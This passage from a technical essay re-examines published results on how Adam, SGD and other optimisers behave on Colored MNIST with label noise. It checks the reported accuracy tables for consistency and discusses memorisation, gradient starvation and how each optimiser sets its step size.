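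The last column shows no advantage for any optimiser. A practitioner who ran all these trials and kept the models with the best validation accuracy would have ended up with models that used the colour rule, whichever optimiser they chose. The column also shows that the late-training improvement did not happen in every run. These models are from the end of the 5,000 steps, so at least ten Adam runs finished training with a test accuracy of about 10%. That result does not fit the suggestion by Naganuma and colleagues that adaptive optimisers fail to learn the spurious feature, because some Adam networks learned it about as well as possible.

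The averages for the highest validation bin are the best evidence in the table that adaptive optimisers differ from the others, because test accuracy played no part in choosing the models. RMSProp and Adam average 22.8% and 16.1% test accuracy, against 10.4% to 12.9% for the rest. All of these are far below the 50% expected from guessing. The spread is wide, however, and Adam's range overlaps that of Momentum SGD. The bin also covers a range of validation accuracies, and models near its lower edge should do better on the test set. If the models used colour alone, these test averages would imply average validation accuracies of 79.6% for Adam and 73.8% for RMSProp. Higher validation averages would mean that the models made some use of shape.

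The oracle columns have much larger gaps, and readers could easily take them as the main result. They need more careful interpretation, because a model can reach high test accuracy on this dataset without recognising digits.

### What the best scores imply

RMSProp's best model scored 89.3% at test. Shape alone can give at most 75%, so the model must have used the reversed colours. Above 75%, each extra point of test accuracy means at least four points less validation accuracy. The model was 14.3 points above 75% at test, so its validation accuracy must have been at least 57.2 points below 75%, or no more than 17.8%. Sampling error could move that limit by a point or two. If the label noise really was 15%, the limit would be about 25%, still far below chance.

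The highest test score in the study, 89.3%, belongs to a network that misclassified more than four-fifths of new images from its own training environments. This is odd for ERM, which rewards following colour. An unstable run, with updates so large that the network overshot and reversed its answers, could have produced this result, but Naganuma and colleagues don't discuss the network. Elsewhere in the paper, they exclude networks whose validation accuracy is no better than guessing, on the grounds that such networks have not been trained. By that standard, the 89.3% should not count as a result.

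The same method gives limits for the other best models. In the next table, the middle column shows the highest validation accuracy compatible with each test score, and the last column shows the validation accuracy the model would have if it ignored shape.

| Best model of | Test accuracy | Highest possible validation accuracy | Validation accuracy if it used only colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 34.0% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
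| Momentum SGD | 34.2% | 81.3% | 63.8% |
| Nesterov | 40.6% | 80.3% | 58.2% |
| RMSProp | 89.3% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| Adam | 73.9% | 75.2% | 29.1% |

Adam's 73.9%, the most interesting of these results, is just under the ceiling for shape and slightly above the 73.0% that Arjovsky and colleagues got from a network trained on greyscale images. If the model's validation accuracy was also close to 75%, ordinary training with Adam had produced an almost ideal digit reader. If it was near 29%, the model was mostly predicting the opposite of what colour indicated, as the RMSProp model did. The tables list only test accuracies, so they don't show which happened. The paper's scatter plots show both accuracies for every run, and a digit reader would appear near 75% on both axes, far from a model that reverses colour.

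Naganuma and colleagues also use the 73.9% to show that their search was thorough, comparing it with DomainBed's published result for Adam in the same environment, 30.0% (±0.3). The comparison is uneven because the published figure is an average, while theirs is the best of 200 trials, chosen with the test data. A higher maximum on Colored MNIST is also not a sign of better tuning, because a search with more failed or unstable runs would find higher test scores too.

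### Averages close to chance

Averaging the ten best models is meant to reduce the influence of one lucky run. For the adaptive optimisers, the averages are 52.8% and 52.4%, suspiciously close to the 50% of a network that gives the same answer to every image. Such failures would rank last on an ordinary benchmark, but they rank first here because a well-trained network scores 10%.

Adam's results fit this reading closely. If the ten models include the one with 73.9%, the other nine average 50.0%. Nine models at exactly 50% and one at 73.9% would have a mean of 52.4% and a standard deviation of 7.2, compared with the reported 52.4% and 6.9. For RMSProp, excluding the model with 89.3% leaves an average of 48.8%.

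Failed training may not be the whole explanation. A network with a test accuracy around 50% could have a validation accuracy as high as 78.8%, far above chance, if it followed shape on many of the images where shape and colour disagree. If failed training explained everything, one might also expect to see it among the non-adaptive optimisers, but none of their 742 trials reached even 41% test accuracy. Perhaps the adaptive optimisers failed more often under the settings tried. The validation accuracies of the twenty models would show whether they had learned anything.

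The reported spreads are another problem. If one of ten numbers is above their mean, the standard deviation must be at least a third of its distance from the mean, because the other nine must average below the mean to balance it. The table applies this bound to each optimiser's best model and ten-model average.

| Optimiser | Best model minus average of ten | Smallest possible standard deviation | Reported |
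|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 19.4 | 6.5 | 0.07 |
| Momentum SGD | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Nesterov | 11.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| RMSProp | 36.5 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Adam | 21.5 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

Only Momentum SGD passes this check. For the other four optimizers, the ten averaged models can't include the one that Naganuma and colleagues list as the best, although both columns are supposed to rank models by test accuracy. If the averages left out networks that scored below chance on the validation images, that would explain the absence of RMSProp's 89.3%, but it is unlikely to explain the absence of SGD's 34.0%. Reading the ± values as standard errors doesn't explain SGD's result either, since the standard deviation would still be only 0.2. The two sets of figures probably come from different collections of runs. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the gap between 14.6% for SGD and 52.4% for Adam is unreliable.

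Naganuma and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds for Colored MNIST. They checked the effect of the seed on two other datasets, and on one of them it changed Adam's test accuracy by about six points. The choice of seed may explain some of the differences between optimisers on Colored MNIST, though a gap of 40 points would be hard to explain this way.

### Related experiments before and since

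No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between early stopping and the last epoch on Colored MNIST, but several have tested part of it.

*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) independently reports a negative relation between validation and test accuracy across different models on Colored MNIST, and warns that choosing models by validation accuracy will give poor test accuracy. But a negative relation across finished models doesn't show what happens to one model as it trains.

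Sanyal and colleagues come closest to addressing the overfitting part, with networks that fitted every noisy label. These networks had three layers, each between 16 and 2,048 units wide, and were trained with Adam for 1,000 steps. All of them completed the full training. Without an earlier checkpoint or matching SGD runs, the experiment can't show whether the last few hundred steps raised test accuracy, or whether Adam contributed.

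Other work has compared Adam with SGD on spurious features without noisy labels. Of these studies, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) is the most favourable to Adam. It uses images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The photograph determines the label, and the digit agrees with it 95% or 99% of the time. For both sizes of network tested, training with Adam gave clearly better worst-group accuracy than training with SGD. The Colored MNIST result is in the same direction but may have a different cause, because Adam's advantage in this study cannot have come from how it handles wrong labels.

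*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* trained networks for 500 passes through a version of Colored MNIST, using all the images at every step. Although this is long training, the paper compares only the final networks. It also chose their settings by accuracy on a balanced mix of colours, which already favours shape.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes digit images with an added pixel that gives away the label, and tests networks on images where the pixel and the digit disagree. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit more than Adam did, but as the pixel became brighter, SGD's accuracy fell more than Adam's. The paper also considers whether SGD might switch from the digit to the pixel with longer training. This seemed unlikely because SGD's accuracy on the conflicting images had levelled off.

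## Why would memorising noisy labels raise test accuracy?

Naganuma and colleagues attribute Adam's rise in test accuracy to memorisation. The networks trained with Adam reached 100% training accuracy, and general rules can reach at most 85%, so the networks must have fitted individual labels. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that this stopped the networks from relying on colour. Colour usually predicts the wrong label in the test environment, so relying on it less would raise test accuracy.

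The training accuracy is good evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't show how memorisation could raise test accuracy. Test accuracy is measured on images the network has never seen, so memorising labels can raise it only if this also changes the network's predictions on new images, and mostly for the better.

### Which labels does the network have to memorise?

A network that follows colour already gets 85% of the training labels right. To reach 100%, it has to memorise the other 15%, where colour disagrees with the final label. Three-quarters of these images (11.25% of the training set) are correctly labelled digits in the less common colour, such as a green 7 with the label 1. Only a quarter (3.75% of the training set) have flipped labels. The remaining flipped labels, on 21.25% of the training set, don't need memorising because colour predicts them correctly.

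These exceptions to the colour rule resemble the test images. In the test environment, 67.5% of 7s are green and have the label 1. If memorising such images in training makes the network more likely to predict 1 for any green 7, its test accuracy will rise.

Memorisation should instead lower test accuracy if the network follows shape. Such a network has to memorise the 25% of images with flipped labels, and if this changes its predictions on similar images, it gets worse at classifying digits. Whether memorisation helps therefore depends on which rule the network learned first.

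### A network that copies labels

To get an idea of how large the effect could be, suppose a network labels each new image by copying the label of a training image chosen at random from those that look similar. Real networks don't look up images in this way, but something similar happens in networks that fit all their training labels. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, give the example of a photograph collection in which 30% of the training dogs are labelled "cat". A network trained to fit every label then calls roughly 30% of new dogs cats, while other classes are unaffected. A network that had learned only the most common label for dogs would call nearly all of them dogs.

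Suppose first that "similar" means the same colour and the same digit class (0–4 or 5–9). The table shows how this applies to a 7, with the two training environments pooled.

| | Red 7s | Green 7s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 7s in training and validation | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Of these, share with label 1 | 94.4% | 34.6% |
| Share of 7s at test | 30% | 70% |
| Of these, share with label 1 | 25% | 96.4% |

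For a new red 7, the network copies a 1 with probability 0.944 and a 0 with probability 0.056. For a new green 7, the probabilities are 0.346 and 0.654. The copied label is right if both it and the new image's label are 1, or if both are 0. On validation images this gives

red: 0.944 × 0.944 + 0.056 × 0.056 = 0.895

green: 0.346 × 0.346 + 0.654 × 0.654 = 0.547

validation accuracy: 0.675 × 0.895 + 0.325 × 0.547 = 78.2%.

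On test images, the copied labels have the same probabilities, but the true labels don't:

red: 0.944 × 0.25 + 0.056 × 0.75 = 0.278

green: 0.346 × 0.964 + 0.654 × 0.036 = 0.357

test accuracy: 0.30 × 0.278 + 0.70 × 0.357 = 33.3%.

The other digits give the same results by symmetry. The copying network's validation accuracy is 6.8 points lower than the colour rule's, and its test accuracy is 23.3 points higher. Almost all the gain comes from images like the green 7, where colour and shape indicate different labels. At test, the colour rule classifies 3.6% of these images correctly, and the copying network classifies 35.7% correctly.

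The result depends on which images the network treats as similar. If only colour matters, the copied label follows the colour rule 85% of the time, whatever the digit. If only the digit class matters, the copied label follows the shape rule 75% of the time. The test label does too, so accuracy is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% in every environment.

| What counts as similar | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on colour-neutral data |
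|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, no copying | 85% | 10% | 50% |
| Same colour | 74.5% | 22.0% | 50% |
| Same colour and digit class | 78.2% | 33.3% | 57.3% |
| Same digit class | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

A network can therefore gain 12 points at test by copying labels from images of the same colour, without recognising digits. Even when the network also matches digit classes, part of its gain comes from matching colour. Random errors that lower the colour rule's validation accuracy by 6.8 points would raise its test accuracy by 7.8 points, a third of the 23.3-point gain.

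The model also assumes that a single training image decides each answer. Memorisation would raise test accuracy less if the network averaged over several images, because exceptions would tend to be outvoted. If the network took the majority label of three images with the same colour and digit class, its validation accuracy would be 81.7% and its test accuracy 28.1%. With more and more images, the majority would almost always agree with colour, and the scores would return to 85% and 10%.

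### How the predictions compare with the published scores

The 33.3% is close to the best scores under oracle selection for SGD (34.0%) and Momentum SGD (34.2%). Naganuma and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet-20, whose best model scored 33.5% with Momentum SGD and 31.5% with Adam. The closeness of these scores to 33.3% is weak evidence for copying, because they come from the luckiest of many runs and the learning curves showed no overfitting with SGD. Random errors in a colour-based network could produce the same scores.

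The averages in the highest bin of validation accuracy allow a fairer comparison. Suppose a network labels a share m of new images by copying the label of a training image with the same colour and digit class, and labels the rest by colour. Its validation accuracy is then 85 − 6.8m and its test accuracy 10 + 23.3m. Adam's average test accuracy of 16.1% corresponds to m = 0.26 and a validation accuracy of 83.2%. RMSProp's 22.8% corresponds to m = 0.55 and 81.3%. Both validation figures fit the highest bin if the bins are ten points wide, as they appear to be, and it runs from 80% to 90%. If RMSProp's networks in this bin used colour alone, their average test accuracy would imply a validation accuracy of 73.8%, which is outside the bin. They therefore probably made some use of shape, though copying is only one way to do so.

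Copying does not explain the highest scores as easily. To score above 33.3%, a network must rely more on shape, relative to colour, than this kind of copying does, or gain from chance-level or reversed answers. Adam's best score of 73.9% is also above the 62.5% that copying by digit class alone would give. If that score came from reading digits, the network had learned to apply the shape rule consistently rather than just copy noisy labels.

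### How to tell the explanations apart

Accuracy within each of the four combinations of colour and digit class can distinguish these cases, while test accuracy alone can't. Colour and shape indicate the same label for red 5–9s and green 0–4s, but different labels for green 5–9s and red 0–4s. The first three models below all have 33.3% test accuracy.

| Model | Test accuracy | Colour and shape agree | Colour and shape disagree | Colour-neutral accuracy |
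|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule with random errors on 29% of images | 33.3% | 39.6% | 30.7% | 50% |
| Copies labels by colour and digit class | 33.3% | 27.8% | 35.7% | 57.3% |
| Follows shape on 36% of disagreements, colour otherwise | 33.3% | 25% | 36.9% | 59.0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape rule | 75% | 25% | 96.4% | 75% |
| Reversed-colour rule | 90% | 75% | 96.4% | 50% |

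Images on which colour and shape agree are the most informative for high-scoring models. At test, the shape rule gets only a quarter of these images right, while the reversed-colour rule gets three-quarters right. The two rules are equally accurate on images where colour and shape disagree, so accuracy on those images can't distinguish them.

Reporting all four combinations separately is still useful. A network that always answers 1 averages 50% over each pair, the same as a coin toss, but at test it gets 75% of the green 0–4s right and only 25% of the red 5–9s.

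### Why the exceptions come last

Memorisation can disturb the colour rule only if the network learns that rule first, which the loss function makes likely. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each image pulls the network's output towards the image's label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to that label. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every image. Colour agrees with the label for 85% of images and disagrees for 15%, so the net pull towards colour is (0.85 − 0.15) × 0.5 = 0.35. Shape agrees with the label for 75% of images and disagrees for 25%, so the net pull towards shape is (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.5 = 0.25.

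Suppose the network has learned to predict the label from colour with 85% confidence. Each image whose label colour predicts correctly now pulls with a strength of only 0.15, and each exception pulls with a strength of 0.85. The two groups' pulls on the colour weight cancel (0.85 × 0.15 = 0.15 × 0.85), so that weight stops growing. The net pull towards shape has fallen to 0.5 × (0.1275 + 0.1275) = 0.1275, about half its initial value. The exceptions supply half of this remaining pull, although they make up only 15% of the images.

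*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this loss of signal. It describes how frequent features leave little gradient for rarer ones, which the network then learns more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy loss in a simplified, linearised network with two coupled features of unequal strength.

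The same paper includes a toy problem in which a network can separate two classes almost perfectly along one axis, and so never learns to use the other. Neither longer training nor Adam changed this. Colored MNIST differs because colour alone can't bring the loss close to zero, and images whose colour doesn't match their label keep contributing to the gradient. The toy problem therefore may not count against the findings of Naganuma and colleagues. If colour matched 99% of noise-free labels, the gradient towards using shape would fall to about 4% of its initial value once the network had learned colour.

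Theories differ on whether the model keeps learning shape in the meantime. Chen and colleagues find that ERM keeps learning shape alongside colour, and that longer ERM training before a switch to methods such as IRM improves the final test accuracy. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), by contrast, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the useful one, which is a combination of two inputs and harder to learn than a single input.

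In experiments with noisy labels, networks usually learn general rules first and memorise individual labels later. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed simple networks trained with Adam. When 20% of the labels were corrupted, the networks still predicted the original label for 96.3% of the corrupted images after five passes through the data. Memorisation began after 10 to 12 passes and was half complete after 18 to 23. Test accuracy peaked before memorisation began and fell as it progressed, which is the usual pattern when there is no reversed spurious feature.

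If Colored MNIST follows a similar timetable, memorisation should raise test accuracy most in large-batch runs, because they make more passes through the training images in the same number of steps. In Naganuma and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 steps give at least 17 passes with the smallest batch and 16 times as many with the largest. But *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that smaller batches reduce reliance on the spurious feature in a two-class Colored MNIST. Comparing the late gains at each batch size, with the number of passes held equal, would help to separate the effect of batch size itself from the effect of extra passes.

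Networks do not always fit clean labels before noisy ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the reverse order on arithmetic tasks, with several optimisers including Adam. A similar order appeared early in training on MNIST when every step used the full training set. Naganuma and colleagues used smaller batches, and many of their networks clearly learned colour, so the usual order is more plausible for their experiment.

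### Evidence from blank coloured images

*Gradient Starvation* also reports that ERM scored 91.1% (±0.4) in training and 23.7% (±0.8) at test on the original Colored MNIST after 1,000 passes through the training data. A model with that test score can have a validation accuracy of at most 82.9%, so at least 8.2 points of the training accuracy must come from fitting individual labels.

Together with two earlier results on the same colour-flip rates, this suggests that memorisation and test accuracy rise together:

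| ERM networks trained by | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (first round) | 85.1% | 11.1% |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| *Gradient Starvation* | 91.1% | 23.7% |

The pattern fits the explanation by Naganuma and colleagues, but the networks and settings differed between papers. *Gradient Starvation* also tuned its settings on the test environment, which may have raised its score.

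A further test in that paper used images that kept their colour but contained no digit. ERM scored 9.4% on them, almost exactly what the colour rule would score, and it was fully confident in its answers. With digits present, its accuracy was 23.9%. The network had therefore learned and retained the colour rule, but something in the digits sometimes overrode it, either their general shape or details that resembled memorised images. Images without digits are unlike anything in the training data, so this is only indirect evidence about how the network treats real digits.

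The paper's own method, spectral decoupling, shows that a network can use shape without first forgetting colour. It adds a penalty on large outputs, which limits how confident the network can become. The resulting network also scored 9.4% on blank images, but with less confidence, and shape outweighed colour when a digit was present. Its test accuracy reached 68.4%. Its training accuracy was 70.0%, below the 75% ceiling for shape, so this gain didn't depend on memorising the training set.

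### Does a memorised label affect new images?

The copying model assumes that memorised labels spread to similar images. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which the labels don't spread. Each input has a core feature that determines the label, a spurious feature that matches the label in most training examples, and many random details unique to it. Without the random details, the network learns the spurious feature first, then learns the core feature to fit the exceptions. The random details let it memorise the exceptions instead, after which the training loss falls to zero and "no more incentives" remain to learn the core feature.

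Bayat and colleagues prove that a linear model's predictions on new examples then almost always follow the spurious feature. The random details of different examples barely overlap, so memorising one example's label has no effect on predictions for others. On Colored MNIST, a network that behaved this way would reach 100% accuracy on training images but score 85% on validation images and 10% on test images. Fitting every training label therefore does not by itself weaken reliance on colour.

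The conflict with Naganuma and colleagues arises partly because the two papers compare memorisation with different things. Bayat and colleagues compare it with learning a core feature that explains every training label. Shape doesn't explain every label on Colored MNIST, and switching from colour to shape would lower training accuracy from 85% to 75%. A network that couldn't memorise would therefore keep using the colour rule. Memorisation can improve on that rule, even though it works less well than reading digits.

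Bayat and colleagues also describe how memorising noisy examples can change a model's predictions on other inputs. In a simple regression task with noisy targets, a model with access to small random details in the inputs fitted the noise in narrow spikes, and its predictions nearby stayed accurate. Without such details, the model had to change its whole function to fit the noisy points, which also changed its predictions for new inputs. They call this second case "ugly" memorisation and note that early stopping generally prevents it. On Colored MNIST, preventing it could leave the model relying on the colour rule.

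Handwritten digits share strokes but also have individual quirks, so a real network probably falls between the two extremes. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found signs of the more isolated kind of memorisation: a small set of neurons was critical for fitting the exceptions to a spurious correlation but had little influence on the majority of examples. The networks were accurate on the exceptions they had trained on but poor on new ones. If Adam's networks stored the exceptions in this way, their test accuracy should have risen only slightly.

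### Why label noise also makes the problem worse

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, reach a conclusion that at first seems incompatible with a gain from memorisation: label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features. They analyse a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples. It can fit every label by using the stable feature (such as shape) or the spurious one (such as colour), and memorising whatever that feature gets wrong. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example adds to them. The spurious solution has the smaller weights, with high probability, if

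‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

The left side is the extra weight that the stable rule needs. On the right, n is the number of examples, γ is the share of examples whose spurious feature matches the label before noise, η is the rate of label noise, and C is the average weight needed to memorise one example.

The right side comes from counting errors. The stable rule gets a share η of the noisy labels wrong, and the spurious rule gets γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η) wrong, so the difference is (1 − γ)(1 − 2η). With γ = 0.85 and no noise, a network using the spurious feature has to memorise 15% of the examples, while one using the stable feature has to memorise none. With 25% noise, they have to memorise 32.5% and 25%, so the stable feature's advantage halves from 15 percentage points to 7.5.

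On the original Colored MNIST, label noise favours colour even more, because colour is assigned using the label after any flip. A network using colour has to memorise 15% of the images, while one using shape has to memorise 25%. The same counting makes the right side of the condition −0.10nC, so the condition holds whenever the shape rule needs at least as much weight as the colour rule, as Qiao and Low assume. A preference for small weights then favours colour even in a network that can memorise everything.

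Simulations and experiments support the theory. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, ERM was almost perfect on the exceptions when there was no noise, but its errors on them rose sharply as Qiao and Low added noise. More training data reduced the errors. On Colored MNIST, ERM did about as well as IRM when there was little noise, but its test accuracy fell much faster as the noise increased. The results on real photographs were less clear. On Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which the background predicts the type of bird, 10% label noise reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4% and IRM's from 87.0% to 58.8%.

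Qiao and Low also report that the methods that memorised more on Colored MNIST had lower test accuracy. They measure memorisation by accuracy on the training images with noisy labels. If colour follows the flipped label, as in DomainBed, predicting from colour alone gets 85% of those images right without memorising any. A high score could therefore reflect reliance on colour, so the comparison doesn't show that memorisation itself lowered test accuracy.

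One of their results creates a difficulty for the memorisation explanation. They trained networks for 20,000 steps with 25% label noise, and ERM memorised the noisy labels while IRM with a strong penalty largely did not. The penalty can reverse the ordinary gradient when the network becomes confident about an example. Yet Naganuma and colleagues found the same late changes with Adam under IRM as under ERM. Where the penalty was strong, those changes are more likely to have come from the penalty discouraging the use of colour than from memorisation. In some of Naganuma and colleagues' runs, however, the penalty was set to take effect only after training had ended, so it would not have stopped those networks from memorising the labels.

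The two findings about noise are compatible because they make different comparisons. Qiao and Low compare networks trained with different amounts of noise, whereas Naganuma and colleagues compare earlier and later stages of training with the same amount. Without label noise, the shape rule would score 100% on both validation and test images. With 25% noise, colour becomes the better rule in training, and a network that learns it scores 10% at test. Memorising the exceptions to the colour rule might raise this to about 33%, which recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to noise. The negative relation that Sanyal and colleagues found among networks that had fitted all their noisy labels is consistent with noise lowering test accuracy and memorisation partly restoring it.

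Researchers could also test this explanation on ColoredMNIST-01, the variant with 10% label noise, where the shape rule scores 90% on both validation and test images. A network that copied labels from training images of the same colour and digit class would score 84.4% on validation images and 67.9% on test images. Once a network has learned shape, memorisation should therefore lower test accuracy on this variant and raise it on the original dataset. If longer training with Adam instead weakened the influence of colour, test accuracy should rise on both.

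## Why did SGD not show the effect?

In the experiments by Naganuma and colleagues, networks trained with SGD did not memorise their training labels, and their test performance did not improve late in training. Adam may lead networks to use different features, in which case an SGD network would keep relying on colour however long it trained. Alternatively, SGD may have been slower, so that training ended before memorisation began. Both explanations depend on how the optimisers set the size of each step.

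### How the optimisers set their steps

SGD changes each parameter θ by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the current batch and η is the learning rate. Momentum SGD also adds a fraction γ of the previous step.

Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

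s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√ŝ + ε).

Here m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝ = s / (1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of steps so far. These corrections make up for both averages starting at zero. β₁ and β₂ control how far back the averages reach and are usually 0.9 and 0.999. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 1 on every batch, another has a gradient of 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.001. On Adam's first step, the second parameter has m̂ = 0.01 and √ŝ = 0.01. Their ratio is 1, so the second parameter moves by the full learning rate, as the first does.

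| Optimiser | Step for gradient 1 | Step for gradient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Momentum SGD (γ = 0.9, after many steps) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Adam | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Momentum makes both steps ten times larger, so one is still a hundred times the size of the other. Adam makes the two steps equal, but only when the gradients are consistent from batch to batch. If the second gradient alternated between 0.11 and −0.09, its mean would still be 0.01, but √ŝ would be about 0.1 and Adam's average step would fall to about 0.0001.

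Adam's rescaling can speed up memorisation in particular. To memorise an image's label, a network needs parameters that respond to details of that image. Such a parameter might have a gradient only when the image is in the batch, which happens about once every 290 steps with 128 images per batch. Most of the squared gradients in Adam's average are then zero, so √ŝ is small and each appearance of the image moves the parameter by about 16 times the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient.

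If the image is an exception to the colour rule, it pulls with a strength of 0.85. It makes up 1/128 of the batch, so the gradient for a detail of size 1 is about 0.0066. Over the 17 passes of the shortest runs, SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 would move the parameter by about 0.001, while Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 would move it by about 0.27, or 240 times as far. The gap should be much smaller in a real network, because most parameters respond to many images, and the gradients from the other images raise √ŝ, which Adam divides by.

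The size of ε matters too. Naganuma and colleagues searched values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³. At 10⁻³, each appearance of the image would move the parameter by only about 5 times the learning rate instead of 16. With an even larger ε, the division has almost no effect and Adam behaves like momentum SGD.

### Had SGD begun to memorise?

Naganuma and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates, 0.00001 to 0.01, for all five optimisers and trained every network on Colored MNIST for 5,000 steps. The same learning rate has a different effect in each optimiser, so a shared range does not treat them equally. Adam's usual rate of 0.001 is well inside the range, but researchers often use rates above 0.01 for SGD. For example, *The Rich and the Simple* uses 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for Adam on simulated data, and *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* uses 0.1 for SGD and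 0.001 for Adam in a language-modelling experiment.

A formula in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* gives an idea of what a low ceiling can do. In a linear model trained with squared loss, gradient descent has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−ηst)

of each pattern in the data after t steps, where s measures how strongly the inputs vary along that pattern. With η = 0.01 and 5,000 steps, a pattern with s = 1 is complete long before the end, but one with s = 0.01 is only 39% complete. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 would bring it to 99%. In this model, the paper's balanced alternative to gradient descent eventually reaches the same solution, so the difference between the two methods is entirely one of timing.

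The SGD learning curves fit the timing explanation. They show no overfitting, so these networks never reached the stage at which test accuracy rose with Adam. This may not hold for every SGD run, because it is again unclear how the 14 runs were chosen. If they had the highest training accuracy, even the SGD networks that fitted their training data best had not started to memorise. If they had the highest test accuracy, other SGD runs might have memorised their labels without appearing in the curves.

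Naganuma and colleagues reject the idea that adaptive optimisers overfit because they train faster, since early stopping made little difference to these optimisers on three other image datasets. But they report Colored MNIST as an exception, so their argument doesn't rule out that explanation there. They also point out that the learning rates that gave high test accuracy lay inside their search range. This is weak evidence about SGD, because their search stopped at 0.01 and can't show how SGD would have performed at 0.1.

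Momentum SGD would make a better test. The search allowed γ up to 0.99999, and with a steady gradient, a γ of 0.99 eventually makes each step 100 times larger. Some of these runs may therefore have moved fast enough to memorise labels. If their test accuracy then rose, speed would be the likely cause, since momentum doesn't rescale parameters individually. But Naganuma and colleagues show learning curves only for Adam and plain SGD.

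The runs also differed in weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so makes individual labels harder to memorise. The table of settings for Colored MNIST lists weight decay of up to 0.01 for SGD and none for Adam, although the text says Adam's search included all of SGD's settings. For plain SGD the effect was probably small. Even with the highest learning rate and the strongest decay, a parameter with no gradient would shrink by 39% over the whole run, and by 5% with a tenth of that decay. Momentum would make the effect stronger.

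### Do SGD and Adam lead to different features?

Timing is enough to explain the SGD result, but other experiments suggest that the optimisers also differ in the features networks end up using. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva and colleagues study data in which one class forms two clusters and the other forms a single cluster, between them but off to one side. A straight boundary that uses one coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both. They prove that gradient descent produces the straight boundary, while a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient produces a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a simpler loss than the usual one.

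On data like the training data, Adam's accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than SGD's at similar training loss. The difference was much larger when Vasudeva and colleagues changed a spurious feature at test time. They trained a two-layer network to separate images of 0 from images of 1 and 2, with a small red patch in the corner of every 0 and a green patch in the corner of the others. They then swapped the colours for testing. Adam scored 86% and SGD 66.6%. A network that used only the patch would have scored 0%, so both networks made considerable use of the digits.

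In this experiment, unlike in Colored MNIST, the digit and the patch each predict every training label. A network can therefore reach 100% training accuracy with either one and has no exceptions to memorise, so Adam's advantage must come from the features the network used or from how far training had progressed.

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested what their networks had learned from images that pair a digit with a car or truck, where the digit is the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. They then retrained only the last layer, on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label, and worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. The SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about cars and trucks, but its original last layer made almost no use of it. An SGD network on Colored MNIST could likewise contain information about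 shape that its predictions don't reflect.

Vasudeva and colleagues' most useful comparison for the timing question uses strings of binary inputs. A complicated function of eight inputs determines the label, and one other input, the spurious one, usually matches the label. They compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both optimisers had reached, which removes most of the difference in speed. Adam still had higher test accuracy, 97.9% against 89.6% for SGD. When they retrained the last layer to recover each feature, the correlation with the complicated function was 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD, and the correlation with the spurious input was 0.36 for Adam and 0.78 for SGD.

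Timing alone is unlikely to explain this result. But the result does not settle the question for Colored MNIST. In the setting that produced it, the complicated function predicts every training label, so a network can lower its loss by learning that function. In Colored MNIST, which has 25% label noise, a network that switches from colour to shape raises its training error.

### Why Adam's advantage is not general

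Adam does not reduce reliance on spurious features in every dataset. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, SGD did better with a faint spurious pixel and Adam with a bright one. Dragutinović and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser, so an unsuitable shared range of learning rates can't explain the reversal. The pattern was the same when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

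They attribute this to the order in which networks learn features. In a simplified network with two linear layers, gradient descent learns features one after another, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the directions of each update to a weight matrix, makes all features grow at the same rate at first. Adam is harder to analyse, but in one special case a sign-based simplification of Adam behaves like a simplified Muon. Learning the strongest feature first helps SGD when that feature is the digit and hurts when it is the spurious pixel.

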